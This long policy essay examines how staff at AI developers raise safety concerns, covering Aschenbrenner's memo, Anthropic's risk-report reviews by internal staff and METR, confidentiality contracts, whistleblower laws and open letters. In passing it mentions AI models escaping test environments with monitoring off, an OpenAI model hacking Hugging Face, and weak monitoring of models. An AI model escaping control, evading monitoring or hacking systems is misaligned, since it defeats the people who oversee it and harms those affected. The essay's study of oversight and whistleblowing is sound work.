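Internal memos rarely become public, and outsiders learn even less often what happened to the people who wrote them. One exception is a memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a June 2024 interview that he had written it the previous year. He argued in it that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its main research secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He showed it to some colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to members of the board.

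By Aschenbrenner's account, the board then pressed the company's leaders about security. The leaders were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and HR gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

Officially, Aschenbrenner's offence was leaking information. He had sent three outside researchers a different document, about the safety measures that more advanced AI would require, and asked for their comments. He said that sharing ideas like this was normal at OpenAI and that he had first removed the sensitive details. When he asked what was confidential, the company cited a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

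OpenAI denies that it fired him over the memo. A spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated his concerns, that they had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. As with the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to the handling of information, while the employee attributed it to his criticism. Both could be partly right, since a company may enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against someone who has annoyed its leaders.

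His signature probably helped the memo with the board, but it also told the company's leaders who had gone over their heads.

### Reviewers inside Anthropic

At Anthropic, some employees criticise the company's safety work as part of their jobs. The Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for flaws in the evaluations that other staff run and the safeguards they build. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's head called it a "second line of defense". The team advises the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decisions.

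In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) alongside a review by two named employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and another by METR. The report assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. According to the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the internal reviewers had the same information as Bowman, Wagner and colleagues and checked the report's facts.

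Both reviews accepted the conclusion but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with the reviewers and had decided to publish without settling all the disputes. The process had also led them to revise their account of how a model might cause harm, and it supported changes to training meant to make models' written reasoning more honest and easier to monitor. Readers could see who had made each criticism and how the authors responded. However, this was a fairly easy test of the company's openness because the reviewers agreed with the main finding.

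Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires the company to seek internal feedback on every risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the feedback before they approve the report. They must then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep it to its mission. An employee can therefore get a written objection to the top of the company without going around her manager. The policy does not say whether the feedback must carry her name, and nobody has to reply to her.

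Timing is another weakness. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months on models already on the market, so an objection may come too late to affect a release. The company also reviews models before using them internally, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes a section to this process. In the same report, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the risk assessment.

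### METR's review and the missing evidence

Outside reviewers can use information from inside a company without depending on the company for their jobs. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

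Some of the evidence behind their judgment appeared only in the internal version, including examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have had a higher opinion of the monitoring, and still cannot check whether METR was right. The review itself appeared under three names. Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to the company's comments.

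Under Anthropic's policy, different readers receive different amounts of the same report.

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | The final, unredacted report |
| All staff with regular clearance | A version with minimal redactions |
| The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report, the internal feedback and the executives' decisions |
| Outside reviewers under the policy's full review process | A version with only legally necessary redactions |
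| The public | A redacted version that discloses each cut |

Anthropic may cut text from the public version to comply with the law, protect trade secrets, prevent harm or preserve someone's privacy. It aims to give a brief reason for each cut. In its 2026 report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic also promised to ask internal and external reviewers whether the cuts were appropriate. Employees who have the complete text can also object if the public version leaves out something important.

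Suppose the tester whose evaluation stopped on the fourth day worked at Anthropic and was one of these employees. She could check whether the full report mentioned the missing days. If it did and the public version did not, she could tell the Responsible Scaling Officer that the cut was misleading. Neither the public nor her colleagues without the full text could make that argument.

In November, Anthropic redacted much more of METR's evidence, including most of what METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Despite the redactions, METR could publish its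 main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR also compared the public and private versions of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

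Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second is a serious reason for secrecy, because faster progress elsewhere would worsen the risks that concern METR. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which reason accounts for more of the missing text.

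Smaller redactions may matter much less. For a March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages left out of the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, beyond the removals it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic has also given six METR researchers roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block their assessments and may request cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a cut without revealing the removed text. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with these researchers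 as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An employee who doubts her manager's judgment can therefore talk to someone who understands the subject, works for another organisation and can publish.

### Why staff hold back

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, considered how outsiders could check whether a company follows its own safety rules. They identified self-censorship as a major difficulty, since employees may not tell reviewers everything they know if they fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or believe that nothing will change. These worries could keep someone quiet in a staff meeting too, particularly if the person who decides on her promotion is in the room.

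Money is another reason staff might keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which groups behaved dishonestly when their members shared a reward, and suggest that a model's release or a rise in the company's market value could have a similar effect. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so employees with shares can now see how the price reacts to bad news. The studies behind this argument mostly come from auditing and other fields, and do not measure how often staff at AI developers keep quiet.

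Some employees also worry about their reputations. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times that people had long been scared of seeming too alarmist or too extreme. Loyalty can also keep people quiet, because someone who thinks her company is safer than its rivals may not want to slow it down. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's efforts to maintain a safety culture but found that many people there expected to muddle through because they thought their company was better run than others.

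Messages from Anthropic's group chat appeared in the press within days of Coxon's resignation. Fear of such leaks may lead employees to write less and executives to share less with them. Companies also have a legal reason to prefer conversation to memos, because it leaves less evidence. Homewood and colleagues note that evidence that a company knew of a danger and failed to respond could help to prove negligence in court. However, spoken objections are easier to ignore than written ones.

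The companies can make a reasonable case that open debate already works. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and Altman addressed the question of a slowdown in front of his staff within a week of Coxon's resignation. At Anthropic, the 2025 reviews contributed to changes in how the company trains its models. Hubinger, who co-wrote one of them, has also warned publicly about human extinction. After David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned and criticised the industry's safety culture, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly called the core of his critique "substantial and correct". Outsiders rarely hear about disagreements that colleagues settle informally, so the public record probably makes internal debate look less effective than it is.

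But most of these examples involve prominent researchers or broad opinions about AI. An employee takes little risk by calling for slower development when her chief executive has just done the same. Telling a manager that next week's release should wait is harder, especially for a junior employee, and none of the examples shows a company delaying a release because a junior employee objected.

Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and bonuses for following the safety rules. They also cite research showing that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management. METR's researchers at Anthropic are well placed to find out whether employees there do the same. But employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may worry about breaking them even in an approved conversation with an outsider, so Homewood and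 colleagues want management to explain exactly what the agreements cover.

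## Confidentiality duties and the legal exceptions to them

Staff at AI developers normally sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and some sign another when they leave. These contracts, along with trade secret law and company rules on publishing, limit what employees can say when raising a concern under their own names. Several laws make exceptions, most of which cover reports to a manager or a government office. Very few cover public statements.

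### The purpose of each duty

A confidentiality agreement usually imposes the broadest of these duties. It can cover anything the company has not made public, including customer data, release dates and what colleagues said in a meeting. A company needs some agreement like this because customers would not hand over their data if any employee could publish it. Confidentiality doesn't justify hiding a breach of the law from the authorities or a skipped test from the company's own board. An employee who breaks the agreement can lose her job, and the company can sue her for damages or ask a court to stop her from saying more.

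Trade secret law applies even to someone who has signed nothing. It protects information that is valuable because competitors lack it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. At a frontier developer, that includes training methods and model weights. The law rewards the company's investment and slows the spread of methods for building dangerous systems. These reasons for secrecy are weaker for information such as the fact that a hacking test ended after four days, which would not help a rival build a better model.

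*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) argues that intellectual property rules shield algorithms from scrutiny and that whistleblower protection could help counter this. One example is Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his non-disclosure agreements when he described how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed his disclosure.

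A non-disparagement clause forbids even criticism based entirely on public facts. Companies use these clauses to settle disputes, often paying a former employee to stop attacking them. The case for applying them to safety concerns is weak because confidentiality duties already protect secrets and defamation law already covers damaging falsehoods, so the clause mostly adds a ban on true statements and honest opinions.

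Researchers also need their employer's approval before they publish a paper. Reviewers can catch errors, trade secrets and dangerous details, but the requirement is hard to defend when they object to the finding itself. In 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for complying, which Google treated as a resignation, and she says the company fired her. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked research that made its Gemini model look worse than rivals. A six-month delay may protect a product, but if the paper is about safety, people keep using the model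 without knowing what the researchers found.

Some technical details are dangerous whoever publishes them, such as a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, or a software flaw that nobody has fixed. An employee has no good reason to post these publicly, and a regulator can receive them in confidence. Once the company has fixed a flaw, the danger does not justify hiding that the flaw existed or how long the fix took.

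### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that the agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, and under company documents, those who did not sign within 60 days of leaving could lose even the vested equity they had already earned. OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange, and the company could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales at which they could turn equity into cash.

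Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity to keep his right to warn the public. He said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI gave way within a week of Vox's first article. On 18 May, Altman wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature on them. He may have signed without reading them closely, but the company's leaders had approved the terms. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement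 clause, unless the company had made the same promise to them. The threat may still have kept former employees quiet for years without OpenAI ever carrying it out, and those who signed and said nothing would have left no public record.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's permission before disclosing information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. Transformer reported that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to prevent disclosures to regulators.

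The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. But it covers only contact with the SEC, so it would not have helped Kokotajlo criticise OpenAI in public. He was free to do that only because he refused to sign, and his former colleagues were free to do so only because the company reversed its position.

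### What contracts permit now

Outsiders know little about the current contracts, because the main developers do not routinely publish them. In May 2024, OpenAI said it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers. A former OpenAI employee can therefore probably call the company reckless, but she can't publish a test log as evidence, because the company's confidentiality agreements still cover trade secrets.

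Anthropic had used similar clauses on a smaller scale. In July 2024, Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained them, and said that people who had signed were free to say so and to raise safety concerns. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that no such clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly or require them to keep the clause secret. This commitment is clearer than OpenAI's announcement, although Anthropic can revise its policy.

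Meta has been much stricter. After Sarah Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a critical book about her time at Facebook, the company used an arbitration clause to bar her from promoting it. Transformer described her on stage in London in late 2025, miming sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook. Her dispute was not about AI safety, but Meta's AI staff could reasonably conclude that the company might act against them too. Much less is public about the exit terms at Google DeepMind and xAI.

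### California

SB 53, in force since January 2026, builds on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that covers employees in every industry. The older law protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of any law. She can report to a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation.

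SB 53 widened what counts as a violation by requiring large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and barring them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that the law now protects any employee who corrects such a statement, but only if they do so by telling the authorities.

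SB 53 also protects some reports of danger when the company has broken no law, but only if they come from a "covered employee". The text on FindLaw defines this as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI expects most staff whose work relates to AI safety to qualify, but a court could read the definition more narrowly. A product engineer who happens to notice a danger might have no protection. Neither law covers contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. The California State Assembly listed the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill.

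The danger must be "specific and substantial" and meet the statute's catastrophe threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. LawAI notes that a danger to 49 people would fall short. So would a cyberattack of any size that a person directed the model to carry out. Employees can rarely calculate such figures for a new technology, so the threshold may discourage them from reporting.

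If the company punishes a covered employee for her report, the statute makes her case easier to prove. According to the text on FindLaw, she must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order the company to stop while the case continues, and must consider whether its conduct would frighten other employees. She can recover her legal fees if she wins. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000 per violation, a trivial amount for a large developer.

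Under SB 53, a covered employee may use the internal channel for anonymous reports if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI warns that someone could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her. The law does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who wrote a report.

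### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The final version dropped the whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, any member of the public will be able to report a critical safety incident to a new state office. The office must review reports from companies but can choose whether to review those from the public.

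This omission matters less than it might, because the Act preserves existing rights and New York's general whistleblower law is stronger than California's. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers former employees and contractors. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if the employer has broken no law, and according to LawAI, serious harm to one person can be enough. Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, but must normally try to tell the employer before reporting externally. A court can order reinstatement and back pay.

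From January, staff in New York will also have more violations to report. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework will face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A large developer that cuts text from a published safety document will have to describe and justify the cut as far as confidentiality allows, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could compare the full text with an employee's account.

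### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people than any American law. It protects employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for a report. Since 2 August 2026, it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. That Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A shortened evaluation could therefore breach the Act if it left the developer unable to meet those duties.

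The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. She can report to her employer or go straight to an authority. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports and lets the office ask follow-up questions. However, the directive did not specifically cover breaches of the AI Act until eight months after the tool opened.

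Unlike the American laws, the directive sometimes protects public statements. An employee can go public if she has reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can also go public if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that an authority would be unlikely to act or would expose her to retaliation. The directive protects her from liability for revealing confidential information she reasonably thought necessary to expose the breach. If her employer punishes her, the employer must prove it had another reason. National courts must be able to provide interim relief and full compensation.

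The directive protects a warning about a dangerous model only if the report concerns a breach of EU law. Breaches include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it, such as when a developer follows its duties only on paper. The protection applies through the national laws of member states. An engineer in Paris can rely on it, but a colleague in San Francisco who sends the same report to the AI Office may not be able to use it to challenge a dismissal in the United States.

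### Federal law and Anthropic's listing

No U.S. federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Staff can use laws written to protect investors if they can present a safety concern as a securities violation. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* mentions companies that break securities law when deploying, marketing or seeking investors for their technology.

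The two most important laws here are the Dodd-Frank Act and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Dodd-Frank protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. It allows double back pay, and if penalties exceed $1 million, the SEC can award the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money. Under a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, it does not protect employees who report only to their managers. Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports as well as reports to federal agencies and Congress, but it mainly covers publicly traded companies.

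When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its staff gained legal protection for reporting suspected shareholder fraud to a manager. An employee who loses her job for doing so can seek reinstatement, back pay and other damages, but she must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. The board's audit committee must also provide a channel for anonymous concerns about accounting. The listing also means that staff who know about an unpublished safety failure that could move the share price must not trade on it, and they could face legal action if they sell shares before a public warning.

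Only some safety concerns count as shareholder fraud. Suppose Anthropic told investors that it followed its safety framework, and an employee reasonably believed that managers knew this was false. She might well have a case if the falsehood would matter to investors. But if the company had honestly told them that its models might escape control, she could not call that danger fraud, however serious it was.

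The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an employee or contractor disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, without liability under federal or state trade secret law, if the sole purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. For example, she can attach a test log to a complaint. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or campaigners, or reports of dangers that involve no suspected violation.

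### The proposed federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill that Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps. It would let current and former employees and contractors report what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a manager, a regulator, the Attorney General or a member of Congress.

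The bill would also protect employees who report security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did in his memo to OpenAI's board. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department did not decide within 180 days. She could win reinstatement, double back pay and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

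LawAI considers the protection for reports of danger the bill's most important feature. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) supports the bill but asks Congress to strengthen it. In its comparison with best practice, AIWI notes that the bill covers no one beyond former employees and contractors. Because the bill refers to a failure to respond to a danger, a company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond if an employee went to a regulator on the day she found a problem. The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so an employee who copied more files than she needed might first have to defend the copying.

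Congress has not passed the bill. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill on its own by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending in November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may help, although the bill has a Republican main sponsor and supporters in both parties.

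Congress could also weaken the state protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on a House package that would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models, including the frontier safety laws of California and New York. The package came from a draft, the Great American AI Act, that has its own whistleblower protections. Even if California's general whistleblower law survived, staff could lose the ability to rely on developers' state-law duty to follow a safety framework, which now makes many skipped tests illegal.

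| Law | Who has protection | What the person must reasonably believe | Who may receive the report | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Attorney General, federal authority, manager, or a covered colleague who can act | Court order against retaliation, legal fees |
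| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | A violation of any law | Government agency, manager, or a colleague who can act | Damages, court order, fine of up to $10,000 |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific public danger | Supervisor or public body | Reinstatement, back pay |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, shareholders and others | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | Employer or authority; the public in some cases | Interim relief, compensation |
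| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Manager, federal agency or Congress | Reinstatement, back pay |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC | A securities violation | SEC | Double back pay, possible award |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Employees and contractors | A suspected violation of law | Government official or lawyer, in confidence | Immunity from trade secret claims |
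| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees, former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a danger, or weak security | Manager, regulator or Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay |

### One concern sent to a manager, a regulator and the public

Suppose the tester from the earlier examples works for a large developer in California and writes a note about the shortened evaluation under her own name. She thinks the model may be able to attack computer networks without human help. Her legal position depends on whether the company's published framework requires the full fifteen days or lets the team lead decide.

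If the framework requires fifteen days and she sends the note to her manager, the older California law protects her, because she is reporting a suspected violation to someone with authority over her. If the framework leaves the decision to the team lead, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a specific danger on a catastrophic scale in order to be protected. As a tester she is almost certainly a covered employee, but the danger is harder to show when the testing was poor, because the evidence may lie in tasks that nobody ran.

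Her position with the Attorney General is similar but better in one respect, because when she reports a breach of the framework, she can attach the log in confidence with immunity from trade secret claims. If the company broke no law, that immunity is doubtful, although SB 53 still forbids a contract that would prevent her from reporting a qualifying danger. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in that case, so her report could be fully protected and still lead to no action.

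If she posts the note on X, she loses most of this protection, even if the company has plainly broken the law. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, however urgent the danger, and the proposed federal law would not protect it either. The constitutional right to free speech restricts the government, so a private employer can usually dismiss her for what she posts. If she had reported to the Attorney General first, she would keep her protection for that report, but the company could say it fired her for the post and might well be able to prove it.

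An employee could leave out confidential facts and write only that AI companies test their models too quickly. California forbids employers from controlling their staff's political activities. This rule might protect an employee who calls for a new law, but it is much less likely to protect one who complains about a single product launch.

### Whether protection should require a broken law

Many of the concerns that AI staff have raised involve no obvious crime. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. The same roundup describes an accord that the heads of the main developers signed with President Trump on 29 September, committing their companies to internal controls and outside auditors. Because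 the accord is voluntary, an employee who found her company ignoring it might have no violation of law to report, unless the company had also misled investors or the public about catastrophic risk.

Sayidali and colleagues argue that protection should cover serious dangers as well as illegal acts. Their example is the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. For decades, federal law has protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger". Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be, and they have not required a catastrophe to happen first. A report that a particular model has twice escaped its test environment, with monitoring switched off, might pass this test, but a general fear that AI will kill everyone probably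 would not.

Under a danger standard, an employer couldn't know in advance which disagreements a court would later call dangers, whereas it can look up whether it has broken a law. A researcher who lost an argument about a release could also describe the decision as dangerous, making it riskier for the company to dismiss her for poor work. Executives also fear losing trade secrets, but that objection is weaker where the report goes only to a manager or regulator in confidence. The difficulty of judging what counts as a danger is more serious, and is probably the best argument for requiring the danger to be specific.

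Since 1999, British law, which covers Google DeepMind's staff in London, has protected workers who report a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. It also protects disclosures to the press in limited circumstances, and it voids contract terms that would prevent a protected report. British companies still keep trade secrets and dismiss people, so protecting reports of danger does not seem to make businesses unmanageable. However, few cases under this law have involved frontier AI, where experts disagree much more about what is dangerous.

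A danger standard would also miss some concerns. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that "public health" might not clearly cover unusual risks, such as AI systems that are very good at persuasion. Retaliation would also remain hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. A broader law might have covered her concerns, but a court would still have had to decide which account was true.

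*What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, proposes protecting reports that a company has circumvented its own internal protocols. This would have covered complaints about OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o in 2024. It would also help a tester who knows how many days of testing the protocol required but can't show that the model is dangerous. But companies write their own protocols, and a company that expected staff to report every breach could promise less testing.

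## Open letters, public posts and resignations

By August 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a public statement about the pace of AI development. American law would protect few of them if their employers objected. Signing with others is safer than posting alone because a company can't easily dismiss hundreds of people at once. But signatories have to agree on a text, which usually includes much less than each of them would say individually.

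### How a staff letter works

Open letters by AI company staff are often organised by people outside the companies. Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI organised Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 statement, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The organisers of We Will Not Be Divided, a letter about military uses of AI, said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The companies cannot fire outside organisers over a letter, and outsiders can collect signatures from staff at rival companies who have never met. They may also have aims that the signatories do not share, so it is worth asking who wrote the text.

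To be verified, a signer has to give the organisers a name and proof of employment. A reply from a work email address is convincing, but the employer controls that account and may be able to see the message. A photo of a staff badge, sent from a private account, avoids this problem but is easier to fake. The organisers then publish either the signer's name or "Anonymous" with the name of the company. Because the organisers have checked each signer, readers can trust the total without knowing every name.

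The organisers still know the name, so the signer depends on their discretion and computer security. If they keep the full list, a hacker could steal it or a court could order them to hand it over. Deleting the proof after checking it reduces both risks, but then nobody can check the count again.

A broadly worded statement attracts more signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he thought it had helped Pacing the Frontier to ask for preparations instead of an immediate slowdown, to say "pace" instead of "pause", and not to spell out how bad the worst outcome could be. People who thought a slowdown premature could therefore sign alongside people who wanted one immediately. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, welcomed the statement but called it "a far cry from real candor". He wanted it to mention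 an option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures.

The signatories' comments show how much people who signed the same text disagreed. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 signatories and 70 comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. At Anthropic, Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's course "an insane and suicidal thing to do". A comment box is an easy way to record some of these differences,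 which the common text and the number of signatories leave out.

Specific complaints rarely fit into such a letter. The tester whose evaluation stopped on the fourth day could have signed Pacing the Frontier, but nobody would have learned about the test from it. If she had asked a thousand people to sign a letter about the test, almost none could have vouched for the facts, and she would have had to reveal confidential information to persuade them.

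Blunt letters can attract many signatures if the names stay hidden. In late 2025 more than 1,000 unnamed Amazon employees warned the company's leaders that its approach to AI would do "staggering damage" to democracy, jobs and the earth, as Paoli (2025) reported in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*. Amazon has far more employees than any frontier developer, so 1,000 signatures there are weaker evidence that the view is common among staff. Readers also can't tell from the list whether the signatories work on AI.

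The best-known letters from staff at frontier developers addressed different people, which probably affected how many signatories withheld their names.

| | A Right to Warn | We Will Not Be Divided | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2024 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Addressed to | AI companies | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | US government |
| Request | Four commitments on criticism and reporting | Refuse the Pentagon two uses of their models | Help develop tools for pacing AI development |
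| Signatures | 13 | Almost 1,000 | 1,324 by 2 August |
| Signatories without a name | 6 of 13 | About half of the first 450 | 267 of the first 1,134 |

### A Right to Warn

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share this knowledge. Staff could therefore hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. Whistleblower laws did not solve the problem because they focused on illegal acts, and many of the risks came from legal ones. The signatories said some of them feared retaliation.

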